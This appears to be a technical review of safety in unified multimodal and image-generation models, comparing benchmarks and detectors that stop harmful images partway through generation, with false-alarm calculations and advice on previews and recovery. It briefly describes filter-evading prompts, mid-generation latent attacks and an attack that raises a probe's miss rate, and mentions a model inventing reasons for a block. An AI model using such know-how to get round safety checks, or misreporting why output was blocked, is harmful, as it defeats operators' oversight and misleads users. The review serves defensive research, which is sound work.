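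Uni-SafeBench reports a fairer comparison but doesn't emphasise it. Janus-Pro and DeepSeek-VL were developed from the same language model. DeepSeek-VL can read pictures but not draw them, and it comes in a chat version with safety training and a base version without. The last column below is calculated from the results on the five tasks that all three models can perform, weighted by the number of requests.

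| Model | Can draw | Safety training | Safe on malicious text requests | Safe on all five shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL Chat | No | Yes | 97.8% | 84.5% |
| DeepSeek-VL Base | No | No | 64.8% | 61.6% |
| Janus-Pro | Yes | No | 63.5% | 56.0% |

Peng and colleagues find Janus-Pro far less safe than the chat version, with a gap of 28 points across the five tasks. The gap is less than 6 points against the base version, which, like Janus-Pro, has had no safety training. About four fifths of the safety loss that seemed to come from unification therefore disappears in this second comparison. The remaining gap comes largely from harmful questions about harmless pictures, and differences in training data could explain it just as well as the ability to draw could.

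In an appendix, Peng and colleagues limit their claim to the way developers currently build unified models. Within that limit their finding is sound, and it means developers should repeat the safety training after combining abilities. It doesn't show that a unified model has to be less safe. To settle that, someone would have to take two copies of one language model, teach only one of them to draw, and then give both the same safety training, which Peng and colleagues did not do.

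Results for individual models also differ between the two benchmarks. Show-o2 was among the safer open models on Uni-SafeBench's text requests, but UniSAFE's judges found 54 percent of its text answers harmful. The wording of the requests probably explains the difference. Uni-SafeBench adapted its text requests from a collection of blunt ones, while UniSAFE placed each harmful element in an ordinary setting so that a simple filter would not catch it. Show-o2 may have kept its refusals only for obviously harmful requests.

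A model can also appear safe because it lacks skill. Show-o, the predecessor of Show-o2, produced no harmful answers when tested on responding to images in UniSAFE. Its severity score shows that it hardly ever refused, so it must have answered and failed to say anything dangerous. Lee and colleagues found that models with better general scores also gave more harmful answers. The correlation was 0.96 for text and 0.53 for images, but they calculated it from only four models, so the image figure could easily be due to chance.

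### Unified models against diffusion models

Skill also complicates the comparison with diffusion models. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave 1,184 unsafe prompts to five unified models and two versions of the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5, with all external filters off. Each model drew ten pictures per prompt, and OpenAI's moderation tool labelled them. On long, descriptive prompts, 28 percent of pictures from Stable Diffusion's Large version were unsafe, as were 20 percent from the faster Turbo version. The unified models ranged from 30 percent for TokenFlow to 61 percent for Janus-Pro.

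The team's explanation is that the diffusion models often misunderstood the prompt. Many of their pictures were meaningless patches or garbled lettering, which the moderation tool almost always labelled safe. To test this, the researchers wrote harmless versions of 50 prompts from the message board 4chan. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures for 80 percent of the unsafe prompts and 75.5 percent of the harmless ones, so the offensive words were not the main cause of the damage. No unified model exceeded 5.5 percent. When the team translated the long prompts into Chinese, neither diffusion model produced anything unsafe, because neither could follow them. Janus, an earlier version of Janus-Pro, still drew unsafe pictures 18 percent of the time.

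A rough calculation supports this explanation for one of the two diffusion models. In a second round, with an image filter on, 2.7 percent of the Large version's pictures for the 4chan prompts were unsafe. If four fifths of its pictures were damaged and therefore harmless, the unsafe share of the intact ones would be about 13.5 percent (2.7 ÷ 0.2), close to Bagel's 14.4 and Janus's 14.7. The same calculation gives only about 4 percent for the Turbo version, so misunderstanding isn't the whole explanation. The 50 prompts were also unusually complex, so the damage rate over all 500 prompts from 4chan was probably lower.

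A damage rate of 75 percent on harmless sentences is surprisingly high for a widely used image generator, and may partly reflect how the team ran the models. The models also differed in their training data, so the results can't isolate the effect of design. On short prompts with the filter on, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was slightly less safe than Bagel (27.7 versus 26.7 percent).

Leng and colleagues also tested another diffusion model, FLUX.1-schnell, using a classifier that agreed with people less often than OpenAI's tool did (73.5 against 89.2 percent of the time). On the long prompts, this classifier rated 35 percent of FLUX.1-schnell's pictures unsafe, compared with 38 percent for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 31 percent for Janus, a unified model. Unified models were more dangerous on average in these tests, but some diffusion models were worse than some unified ones. None of the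 open models could refuse a prompt, so a diffusion model that learns to follow complicated prompts will probably lose whatever protection it got from misunderstanding them.

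## Can a diffusion model's harmful image be caught before it is finished?

When a model can't refuse a request for a harmful image, another program has to stop the image. Some unified models, such as SenseNova-U1, generate images by diffusion or flow matching, so a program built to monitor an ordinary diffusion model while it generates an image could also monitor them.

A check on the prompt cannot determine what the image will show. In *Wukong Framework for Not Safe For Work Detection in Text-to-Image systems*, Liu, Zhang and Long (2026) generated ten images for each of 7,640 prompts, each from different random noise. Ninety percent of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image, but only 54 percent of the images were unsafe. One prompt about fingers on bare flesh produced a harmless study of hands from one starting point and a sexual image from another. A check on the finished image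 can distinguish the two, but by then the model has completed the computation and the image exists.

### Estimating the finished picture

Most diffusion models work on a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that a decoder later turns into pixels. In training, developers mix a clean latent z_0 with random noise ε:

$$z_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,z_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon$$

Here a_t, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the clean latent survives at step t. To draw, the model counts t down from its highest value, where the latent is nearly all noise, to 0. At each step the network predicts the noise. Rearranging the equation then gives an estimate of the finished latent, which Han and Lee use to look for trouble on the way:

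$$\hat z_0 = \frac{z_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\;\varepsilon_\theta(z_t,t)}{\sqrt{a_t}}$$

Here ẑ_0 is the estimate, z_t is the current noisy latent, and ε_θ(z_t, t) is the noise predicted by a network with weights θ. The model computes that prediction anyway, so the estimate adds almost no computation.

If one number in the latent has a clean value of 0.5, noise of 1 and a_t = 0.36, its noisy value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1. If the network predicts the noise perfectly, the estimate of the clean value is (1.1 − 0.8) / 0.6 = 0.5, which is correct. If it predicts 0.9, the estimate is (1.1 − 0.72) / 0.6, or about 0.63. The error of 0.1 in the predicted noise becomes an error of about 0.13 in the estimate, because the formula multiplies it by √((1 − a_t)/a_t). The same prediction error would move the estimate by about 0.49 near the start of generation, with a_t = 0.04, but by only about 0.02 near the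 end, with a_t = 0.96.

Early predictions are also worse because many different pictures could still emerge from the noise, and the network predicts something like their average. At this stage, a figure who might end up clothed or naked is a blur.

Flow matching allows the same trick. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, write the mixture as x_t = t·x_1 + (1 − t)·x_0, where x_0 is noise, x_1 is the clean latent and t runs from 0 to 1. The network predicts the velocity v, the direction from noise to picture, and the estimate is

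$$\hat x_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v$$

SenseNova-U1 predicts the clean image directly, so it doesn't even need this conversion.

In a published example from a fast nine-step generator, the decoded estimate shows a recognisable scene after three or four steps, while the latent still looks like noise. Han and Lee used CLIP to score how similar the estimates were in content to the finished pictures. The similarity passed 0.90 with 15 steps left and 0.95 with 10 left. These scores are encouraging, but two pictures can be very similar overall and still differ in the one detail that breaks a rule.

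### Using the generator's internal activity

A detector can look for harmful content before the picture is recognisable. Liu and colleagues started generating an image with the prompt "A girl is covered with blood in the bathroom" and switched after a single step to "A dog is on the grass". The finished picture still had blood in it. The first steps had evidently fixed much of the content while the latent still looked like static.

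The detector Wukong relies on cross-attention, the part of Stable Diffusion that measures how strongly each region of the emerging image matches each word of the prompt. At step 10 of the usual 50, Wukong reuses the weights of one cross-attention layer to measure how strongly the regions match seven words for unsafe content, such as "violence" and "sexual". A few newly trained layers turn the result into seven probabilities, and generation stops if the highest exceeds 0.5.

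Liu and colleagues trained these layers on 70 percent of their prompts, plus an equal number of harmless photo captions. GPT-4o-mini labelled the pictures, OpenAI's moderation model was used as a second check, and people checked about a tenth. Wukong's recall was 91 percent on held-out prompts from the same collection. On two collections it had not trained on, its recall was 81 percent for prompts from real users (I2P) and 91 percent for machine-written ones (CoPro). OpenAI's moderation tool, given only the prompts, had a recall of 70 to 75 percent on the three sets.

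Wukong was less accurate on prompts designed to fool filters. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe case above a random safe one, was 0.95 on its own test set and between 0.83 and 0.92 on three sets of these prompts. The paper gives no false-alarm rate. It describes Wukong's accuracy as comparable to an image filter's, but the team did not run an image filter on the same pictures.

Stopping at step 10 takes about 1.9 seconds. Liu and colleagues report that a full generation with an image filter takes over 10 seconds and that stopping early is more than five times faster. But their timings for the separate parts add up to about 7.9 seconds for 50 steps, so the speed-up is closer to fourfold without counting the filter's running time.

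Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, found a signal that needs less machinery. Many diffusion models run their network twice at every step, with the prompt and without it, and then exaggerate the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. This is called guidance. The team's detector, CSTI, takes the activations of one layer in both runs and subtracts them:

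$$D_t = H_t^{\,p} - H_t^{\,\varnothing}$$

H_t^p is the layer's activity with the prompt p, H_t^∅ is its activity without a prompt, and D_t is the change the prompt makes. CSTI records the average change and its typical size in each channel of the layer at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. It then makes a single decision with logistic regression, a very simple classifier.

For each generator and type of content, 144 examples of the forbidden subject and 256 harmless ones were enough to train CSTI, none of them attack prompts. Another 200 harmless examples set the threshold. CSTI stops a picture if no more than 14 of those 200 scored at least as high, which limits false alarms to about 7.5 percent when real harmless requests resemble the examples. The false alarm rate in the team's tests averaged 4.2 percent.

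At a threshold with a 5 percent false alarm rate, CSTI caught an average of 92 to 96 percent of unsafe prompts across eight collections on each of five generators. The worst single result was 78 percent, for a set of attack prompts on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Stopping after step 15 cut the running time of a blocked request by 61 to 72 percent, and requests that pass continue as before. However, CSTI depends on guidance, and many sped-up generators skip the run without the prompt, so CSTI has nothing to subtract.

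The team also tested both detectors on 1,600 harmless prompts chosen because they sound unsafe. CSTI wrongly stopped 5.3 percent of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3 percent on version 3.5. Wukong wrongly stopped 20.4 and 18.2 percent, figures that help fill the gap in Wukong's own paper. Both detectors had trained on 200 prompts from the same collection, so the results don't show how they would handle unfamiliar kinds of tricky wording.

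### Looking at a rough picture

Wukong and CSTI must be trained separately for each generator, because a detector trained on one network's internal activity doesn't work on another's. *FlowGuard* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this retraining by turning every generator's latent into a small picture and using one classifier for all the pictures.

The normal decoder is a large network. FlowGuard replaces it with a linear map, which computes each pixel as a weighted sum of latent values plus a constant:

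$$\hat x_t = W z_t + b$$

W and b are the weights and constants, fitted to make the map's output resemble the real decoder's. Fitting them on as few as 100 pairs of latents and images gives a blurred but legible picture of 128 by 128 pixels, with the colours slightly off. Yang and colleagues apply the map to the noisy latent z_t instead of the clean estimate, so they have to filter out fine grain before classifying. Using the clean estimate would probably have given a clearer picture for very little extra work, at least in the middle steps.

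They trained the classifier on about 23,000 generations from five models, labelled by a vision-language model. Training began with nearly finished pictures and moved gradually to noisier ones, back to step 20 of 50. People labelled the test pictures. At step 20, recall was between 88 and 94 percent on the five models used in training. For four other models, the team fitted only the linear map, and recall was 87 percent on Qwen-Image, 85 percent on Z-Image, and about 65 percent on both SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5. An operator would still have to test the shared classifier on each new model.

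The FlowGuard paper reports precision rather than a false alarm rate, which makes the detector's false alarms easy to overlook. The test set for Qwen-Image had 496 unsafe pictures and 200 safe ones. With recall of 87.1 percent and precision of 88.7 percent, FlowGuard caught 432 unsafe pictures but also flagged about 55 safe ones, more than a quarter of those in the test. A similar calculation gives false alarm rates of about 8 percent for Stable Diffusion 3 and 20 percent for PixArt. Precision was high only because most of the test pictures were unsafe, and it would be much lower on a real service, where most pictures are safe.

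Yang and colleagues report that the linear map reduces decoding time from 8.1 seconds to 0.2 and uses over 97 percent less memory. The time saved may be smaller in practice, since Liu and colleagues' full decoder took less than half a second on a single graphics card.

Wang and colleagues' detector, part of a larger system called InGuard, classifies the clean estimate without turning it into a picture. They changed the input layer of a standard image classifier to accept latents, then trained it on latents of ordinary photographs to match the features the original classifier found in the same photographs. They then trained it further on up to 50,000 labelled estimates from each generator. Preparing 50,000 for InternVL-U, a unified model, would take one graphics card more than five days at the reported 9.2 seconds each.

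The detector runs after 4 of 9 steps on the fastest generator and 9 of 20 on InternVL-U. It covers pornography, gore and five cartoon characters, including Elsa and SpongeBob. The labelling rules count any visible blood as gore, so flagging a first-aid picture of a bleeding arm would count as correct on this test, even if the picture would be useful to an instructor. Wang and colleagues put all pictures derived from the same source image in the same set, either training or test, but they built both sets by the same process, so the detector's results on prompts from elsewhere are unknown.

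### Prompt, halfway point or finished picture

*InGuard* compares all three kinds of check on the same 10,000 prompts. The results below are for InternVL-U. False alarms are the share of requests flagged even though their picture was, or would have been, safe.

| Check on InternVL-U | Recall | False alarms | Drawing steps used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 95.1% | 37.8% | 0 of 20 |
| Clean estimate | 90.9% | 7.8% | 9 of 20 |
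| Finished picture | 93.4% | 7.3% | 20 of 20 |

The prompt check catches the most, but it also flags more than a third of the requests that would have produced a safe picture. Most of those prompts were themselves risky. On harmless prompts, its false-alarm rate was only 3.8 percent. The false-alarm rates for the two picture checks probably also include risky prompts, since the complete system, which contains the halfway detector, interferes with only 3.1 percent of harmless requests.

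On InternVL-U, recall was two and a half points lower when images were checked halfway through generation instead of at the end. Out of 1,000 unsafe pictures, the final check would miss 66 and the halfway check 91, over a third more. The drop was smaller on the other generators with comparable figures. Halfway recall was a tenth of a point lower on FLUX.2 and slightly higher on Z-Image-Turbo, but the halfway check raised more false alarms on both. InternVL-U was the only unified model tested, which is too little evidence to tell whether unified models are harder to check in general.

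InGuard uses its prompt check mainly to sort requests. It blocks the plainly unsafe ones. For risky ones, it alters the request's internal representation so that the model draws something milder, and the halfway detector then examines the result. On InternVL-U, the alteration turned 54 percent of the unsafe pictures in the flagged group into safe ones.

### Stopping early or waiting for a clearer picture

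Stopping an image earlier saves more computation, but the operator has weaker evidence to judge. Using step 5 alone, CSTI caught 88 percent of nudity prompts and 85 percent of violent ones, with a 5 percent false alarm rate. It caught 92 percent overall using step 15 alone and 94.5 percent using steps 5, 10 and 15 together. FlowGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from about 0.75 at step 10 to 0.95 near the end of generation.

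The savings in computation matter less than the papers suggest, because they apply only to the pictures that the detector stops. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 requests would produce a harmful picture, and a detector with 95 percent recall and 5 percent false alarms stops generation after 15 of 50 steps. Stopping the harmful pictures would save less than 0.7 percent of the service's image-generation computation. The detector would also stop about 50 harmless pictures, bringing the total saving to about 4 percent, most of it from legitimate requests.

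An early detector therefore suits a service under heavy attack, or a category so serious that the model should never finish the image. For everything else, it seems better to stop only the clearest cases early and let the model finish doubtful images so that a stronger check can judge them. Checking at several steps also creates more chances to flag a harmless image by mistake, a problem that token-based generators share.

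In a mixed sequence, a detector may miss the harm even if it sees the picture perfectly. All four detectors would let through the picture of the neighbour at the bus stop unless they also received the warning beside it.

### Why the scores cannot be ranked

It is tempting to put the four detectors in order of recall, but they took different tests.

| Detector | Decision after | Counted as unsafe | Recall | False alarms |
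|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wukong | 10 of 50 steps | Pictures | 81–91% | No rate in its own paper |
| FlowGuard | 20 of 50 steps | Pictures | 65–94% | About 8–28%, calculated |
| InGuard | 4 of 9 to 9 of 20 steps | Pictures | 91–96% on three generators | 7–9% on the same three |
| CSTI | 15 of 50 steps | Prompts | 92–96% | 5%, fixed for the test |

The middle column matters most. Li and colleagues want CSTI to stop a risky request whether or not it would have succeeded, so they count every unsafe prompt as a case to catch. If an attack prompt happens to produce a harmless landscape, Wukong is marked down for letting it through, even though that is correct by the picture labels it was trained on. This probably explains part of Wukong's lower recall in their comparison, which averaged between 76 and 87 percent.

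The choice of prompts affects the score as much as the choice of detector, so a detector's score on one collection of prompts is a poor guide to its score on another. In the same comparison, Wukong caught 96 percent of one collection of nudity prompts and 48 percent of another, both on the generator Z-Image. The team had also adapted Wukong to an architecture it was not designed for.

CSTI performs strongly at step 5, but so little of the picture exists by then that the detector may mostly be recognising the prompt from its effect on the generator. That would still be useful, since CSTI did far better than three separate prompt filters, which averaged between 25 and 43 percent. But like a prompt check, it would then stop some risky requests that were about to produce harmless images.

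A good test would run one prompt from several random starting points, some leading to safe pictures and some to unsafe ones, and check whether the detector can tell them apart. Liu and colleagues' dataset has this structure, but they sampled one starting point per prompt for their evaluation.

### Correcting the picture instead of stopping it

Once a detector can track risk while an image is being generated, a program can use it to steer the image away from harmful content. Han and Lee leave the generator's weights unchanged and use reinforcement learning to train a small controller that decides every few steps whether to intervene and how strongly.

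The latent probe is a small network that predicts an image's risk score from the diffusion model's clean estimate, which is its prediction of the finished image partway through generation. The score combines the results of two existing tools, NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service. Decoding each estimate into a picture and scoring it with these tools is too slow to repeat thousands of times in training, so the probe skips both steps. On ordinary generations, it missed 4 percent of unsafe cases.

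At a control step, the generator makes three noise predictions, with no prompt, with the user's prompt and with a prompt describing unsafe content. Subtracting the prediction without a prompt from each of the others gives a "user" direction and an "unsafe" direction. The controller weakens only what the two have in common. If a number in the user direction is +0.30 and the matching number in the unsafe direction is +0.20, the shared part is 0.20. If the signs differ, or the unsafe number is smaller than 0.05, the shared part is zero. The corrected prediction is

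$$\tilde\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon_t^{\text{base}} - \kappa\,a_t\,d_t$$

where ε_t^base is the generator's normal prediction, d_t the shared part, κ a fixed scale and a_t the controller's chosen strength, from 0 (leave it alone) to 1. (This a_t has nothing to do with the noise level in the earlier formula.)

The controller learns from a reward at each control step:

$$r_t = \lambda_s(t)\,(\hat s_{t+m}-\hat s_t) - \lambda_i\,\eta\,a_t^2 - \lambda_d\,\lVert z_t - z_t^{\text{base}}\rVert^2$$

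The first term rewards any fall in the probe's risk score ŝ since the previous check, m steps earlier. The second penalises strong interventions, and the third penalises moving the latent away from where it would otherwise have gone. The λ coefficients and η set the weights, and λ_s grows towards the end of generation, when the estimate is more reliable. A final reward favours an attractive image that matches the prompt and penalises one that the two safety tools still flag as unsafe.

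Han and Lee trained the controller on 1,400 unsafe prompts and 1,400 harmless captions, then tested it on 647 other unsafe prompts from the same collection. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the share of inappropriate pictures fell from 41 percent to 21 percent in one of the paper's tables, and to 19 percent when averaged across the categories in another. SAFREE, which needs no training, lowered it to 21 percent. On prompts rewritten to evade filters, the share fell from 49 to 17 percent, compared with 20 percent for SAFREE.

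The improvement over SAFREE is therefore modest, and roughly one picture in five is still inappropriate, far too many for a product without a further check. The main score also comes from the same two safety tools that supplied the reward, so it could overstate how well the controller works. Han and Lee checked for this with a third classifier that was not used in training, and report that the gain over SAFREE remained statistically significant on all three generators.

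Safety depended heavily on the reward at each step. When the team removed it and rewarded only the finished picture, the controller could not learn which intervention had helped, and 31 percent of pictures were inappropriate. Removing the final reward instead kept most of the safety but noticeably lowered picture quality on a standard measure.

The controller showed its clearest advantage when Han and Lee attacked the drawing process. They started with a harmless prompt, switched to a matching sexual one partway through and nudged the latent towards unsafe content. When the attack began with 35 steps left, 28 percent of the images made with the controller were inappropriate, compared with 60 percent from the unprotected model. With 15 steps left, the figures were 48 and 65 percent, because the controller had less time to correct the image. Few real attackers can alter the latent partway through,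 and those who can are usually able to switch the controller off as well.

An attacker who targeted the whole control loop raised the probe's miss rate from 4 to 17 percent. A system that corrects pictures would therefore still need to check the finished picture. It could also record how strongly it intervened, so the surrounding software could tell the user when a picture no longer quite matches their request.

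## Can an image built from tokens be stopped partway?

Software can stop a token-based generator after any token by not generating the next one, but knowing when to stop is harder. Halfway through, a detector may have only the top of the picture to examine, or a version of the whole with very little detail. A diffusion model produces an estimate of the whole picture at every step, so a detector can always examine the full frame.

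Nobody seems to have published a test of a safety detector on unfinished token-based images. In October 2026, Li and colleagues compared four detectors that work during generation, but all five of their generators used diffusion or flow matching. Han, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *VCE*, described safety mechanisms for autoregressive image models as underexplored, and *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) contains much the same complaint. The nearest evidence comes from several teams that judge the quality of unfinished token-based images so they can drop the bad ones early. A safety check would have to work with the same unfinished images.

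### What exists halfway through

Suppose a swimming coach asks for a four-step guide to getting into a pool safely, with a picture for each step, and the policy forbids nudity. The first picture shows a woman standing at the edge. If the picture measures 384 by 384 pixels and each token covers 16 by 16 pixels, it is a 24-by-24 grid of 576 tokens. A checker that runs every four rows runs six times, after 96, 192, 288, 384, 480 and 576 tokens.

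After eight rows, a third of the tokens, a model that works row by row might have drawn the woman's head and bare shoulders in full detail, but she could be wearing a strapless swimsuit or nothing at all. After twelve rows, the image probably shows which, and stopping there would avoid generating the other 288 tokens. If the violation is in the bottom four rows, only the last check can catch it, after all the tokens have been generated.

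The outcome may still be undecided at row eight. In *Progress by Pieces*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2025) took half-finished pictures from Janus-Pro that still matched their prompts and had the model complete each one many times. Many of the results repeated objects or left them out. The researchers attribute this to the lack of a plan for the whole canvas. A model asked for eight bears, for example, may draw the first one so large that the others never appear. The same head and shoulders could therefore become either a swimsuit picture or a nude, so even a perfect checker of the partial image could only estimate the risk.

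*Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2024) introduced the best-known early coarse-to-fine model, VAR, which draws a 256-pixel picture in ten steps. Tang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Visual AutoRegressive modeling by Searching Representative Samples*, list its grids, which measure 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10, 13 and 16 tokens along each side. The first eight hold

$$1+4+9+16+25+36+64+100=255$$

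tokens, and the last two add 169 and 256, for a total of 680. After eight of the ten steps, only 37.5 percent of the tokens exist.

Stopping VAR after the eighth of its ten grids would save 62.5 percent of the tokens but a smaller share of the time, because VAR produces all the tokens of a grid at once. In *Collaborative Decoding Makes Visual Auto-Regressive Modeling Efficient*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2024) handed the last two grids to a much smaller model, which cut the time for a batch of 64 pictures from 3.62 to 2.11 seconds. Those grids must therefore have taken at least 42 percent of the original time. Image quality hardly changed, which suggests that the first eight grids had already determined what the pictures would show.

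Much of a picture's layout is set before a checker could tell what the picture shows. Tang and colleagues changed the random numbers at a single step and compared the finished pictures. Changes in the first two grids altered the layout, but those grids hold only five tokens between them, too few for any checker to find a swimmer. Later changes mostly affected texture and edges. Chen, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *TTS-VAR*, studied Infinity, a larger model with 13 steps. Rough outlines appeared at the third step, but automatic quality scores for the partial pictures did not agree well with scores for the finished ones until about the seventh. Choosing between candidates at the fourth step made the final results worse.

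### Three ways to check an unfinished picture

The most direct check decodes what exists and shows it to an image classifier or a vision-language model. For a coarse-to-fine model, the software enlarges every grid so far to full size and adds them together:

$$f_k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{up}(r_i)$$

Here r_i holds the visual features of grid i, "up" enlarges them, and f_k is the running total after k steps. The decoder can turn f_k into a blurred but complete picture at any step. With a row-order model, the software must either decode a strip or fill the missing rows, and a classifier might react to the filler.

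Park and colleagues had GPT-4.1 examine the top quarter of each picture and then the top half. It rejected a picture only if the picture could no longer match the prompt, for example because it already contained too many objects. A missing object was not a reason to reject, because it might still appear further down. The same rule would suit a safety check. The models in both studies cannot revise a token once it exists, so a clearly visible forbidden object is a good reason to stop. If the top half contains no forbidden object, one could still appear in the bottom half.

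When an unfinished picture shows bare shoulders, a safety check should answer "not yet clear." Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Generate Images with CoT?*, built a judge that first decides whether an unfinished picture is clear enough to assess. They used Show-o, which fills in blanks over 18 rounds and usually produces its first clear image between rounds 8 and 12. Without the clarity test, judging every round and keeping the best of 20 candidates raised Show-o's score for matching prompts from 53 to only 55. Judging only the finished pictures raised it to 63. The early pictures were too blurred to judge and the late ones were too similar to rank. A safety check doesn't have to rank pictures, so similarity would matter less, but blur would matter just as much.

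Decoding can also be slow. Park and colleagues' checks, together with prompt rewriting, increased the time for four candidates from 23.9 to 36.5 seconds. A small classifier would be faster, but Yang and colleagues report that classifiers built for finished pictures do little better than chance on the noisy intermediate images of diffusion models. This result may not apply to a sharp picture with its lower half missing, but it is still a good reason to train the classifier on unfinished pictures.

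Guo and colleagues' method of labelling unfinished pictures could be adapted for safety. They had Show-o complete each unfinished picture four times and labelled it promising if any of the results was good. A developer could complete the coach's picture 20 times from row eight. If three of the results contain nudity, the unfinished picture should be labelled with a risk of 15 percent rather than as "safe" or "unsafe".

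A checker could instead classify the tokens themselves and skip the decoder, which would take less computation. But Han and colleagues point out that each token in a row-order model describes only a small patch. A patch of skin may produce the same token in a portrait as in a nude, so the classifier would have to read the arrangement of many tokens. In coarse-to-fine models, an early token covers too much of the image. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *ScaleErasure* that unsafe and unrelated content is severely entangled within single tokens at low resolution. Later grids only correct the running total, f_k, so a classifier should probably read f_k rather than the newest grid alone. The classifier would also need retraining for every new tokenizer.

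The remaining option is a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activations and might give the earliest warning. *SACE* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Infinity commits to the concepts in a prompt at the very first step. If this is right, a probe could detect a request for nudity before anything is visible. But until the model samples its first token, its activations depend only on the prompt, so a probe at that point would amount to a prompt check. It would give the coach's request the same score every time, whether or not the woman ended up in a swimsuit.

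Probes at later steps could also respond to what the model has drawn so far. CSTI, which detects problems by comparing a diffusion model's activity with and without the prompt, may be adaptable because Janus-Pro and other token-based models also run with and without the prompt at every token. Until someone tests this, it is probably safest to use a probe as a low-compute first check and decode the picture before deciding to stop.

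### How false alarms add up

Suppose each of the six checks on the coach's picture would wrongly stop 1 percent of harmless pictures. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one check stops a harmless picture would be

$$1-0.99^6\approx 5.9\%$$

The whole guide has four pictures and therefore 24 checks. By the same calculation, the coach would have a 21 percent chance of losing at least one harmless picture.

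Real checks are correlated because they examine much of the same material. After row twelve, the checker looks again at the eight rows it has already judged, so it may repeat an earlier mistake. With six checks, the chance that a harmless picture is flagged at least once could be anywhere from 1 percent, if the same pictures trigger every check, to 6 percent, if no picture triggers more than one. Assuming that the checks are independent therefore gives a figure close to the worst case.

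An operator can set the threshold without knowing the correlation. It generates pictures for many harmless requests, records the highest of each picture's six scores, and compares new pictures with those. CSTI makes only one decision per picture, but its rule for setting a threshold would work here too:

$$\frac{1+\#\{i:\,s_i\ge s\}}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

In this version, s is the new picture's highest score so far, the s_i are the highest scores of n harmless pictures, and # counts how many of those are at least as high as s. α is the false alarm rate the operator will accept for the whole picture. With 200 harmless pictures and α at 1 percent, the system stops a picture only if at most one of the 200 scored at least as high. With fewer than 99 harmless pictures, it could never stop anything at that α. As with CSTI, the harmless examples must resemble real requests.

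Early scores are less reliable, and a few extreme scores at row four could push the shared threshold too high for later checks. The operator can prevent this by first converting each score into a rank among harmless pictures at the same row. Fewer checks would also help. In *TTS-VAR*, choosing between two candidates at two well-timed steps matched the prompt slightly better than choosing at six (0.713 against 0.711). That result concerns quality, but it suggests that checking nearly the same picture repeatedly adds little.

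### What the user may see before the stop

Stopping an image partway achieves less if the user has already received most of it. OpenAI lets developers stream images as they form. *Image edit streaming events* describes an event that the API sends when a partial image is available, with data "suitable for rendering as an image". OpenAI lists a separate event for the completed image. Neither description mentions a safety check.

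According to *How can I get the progress percentage of image generation* on the company's community forum, developers can request one to three partial images, and each is the actual picture, as in ChatGPT. A post in *Introducing support for remote MCP servers, image generation, Code Interpreter, and more*, on the same forum, describes them as arriving from top to bottom. This doesn't prove that the model draws in rows, because the display may work differently from the generator.

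In *Image Generation*, a user complains that pictures in ChatGPT sometimes start and then vanish at 25, 50 or 75 percent. The user blames a moderation step during generation, and says that the API then returns only a moderation error but still bills for the attempt. Someone replying to jack.k in *Multimodal / Vision Safety Alignment* also says that inspection of the output can end generation. These are users' accounts, not documentation, but they make it likely that people see part of some images before a check removes them. OpenAI's check of the finished image can block the final picture but not a preview that has already left the server, unless another check covers previews.

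A partial image can do harm. Three quarters of a 24-row picture is 18 rows in full detail, enough for a recognisable face and most of a body, and the app can save each preview as it arrives. An operator could hold back each preview until it passes a check, which would add a short delay. For edits to photographs of real people, sending no previews would be safer.

### Continuing the answer after a stop

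Suppose the check after row twelve stops the coach's first picture. The sequence then contains the text of step one, an opening image marker and 288 image tokens, but no closing marker.

The software could add the closing marker itself to let the model return to text. But half of the image's tokens would be missing, and the model's training data probably included no such images. In UniAR, where the size of the grid is stated in advance, the number of tokens would also not match the stated size. The text that follows could be erratic. Filling the missing rows with blank tokens would fix the format, but half of the nude image would remain in the context.

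Cutting the sequence back to just before the opening marker is cleaner. Each token depends only on earlier ones, so the picture doesn't affect anything before the marker. The software can delete the marker and everything after it, along with the stored activations for those tokens, which the model reuses to save time. But the model then has no record of the failure, so it may start the same picture again or refer to an image that isn't there.

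Keeping the stopped picture in the context avoids this, but every later token then depends on it. The other three pictures might show the same undressed woman, and a user could ask the model to "finish the first one". A failed image may also make the system too strict. In *DALL·E becomes overly sensitive after one blocked image*, a user reports that after blocking one image, ChatGPT also blocked harmless requests in the same chat but accepted the same prompts in a new one. The report concerns an older image model, and the cause of the behavior is unknown.

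A short written record, such as "picture 1 withdrawn after an automatic check", can replace the picture. The record should not describe the forbidden content, because the model might then draw it. The operator can keep the details in a separate log for anyone who investigates misuse.

The coach also needs an explanation, especially if she saw the picture appear and vanish. The model may invent a reason if the checker doesn't supply one. The error message in *API Issue* gives the stage of the block ("output") and the category ("sexual"), which is enough for an honest one-sentence explanation. That explanation should attribute the block to the picture rather than the request, since the coach never asked for nudity and the check may be wrong.

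Models would need training to stop an image partway. Aerni and colleagues trained Janus-Pro to refuse only before an image began, and each refusal ended the answer. A developer could add examples in which the model breaks off an image, explains why in text, and continues its answer. Until models are trained this way, a fixed message from the software is more reliable, though it will fit the surrounding text less well.

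Another attempt may produce an acceptable picture, but every attempt is also another chance for the check to miss something. If a share p of attempts is unsafe and the check misses a share m of those, a system that retries until a picture passes will deliver an unsafe one with probability

$$\frac{pm}{pm+(1-p)}$$

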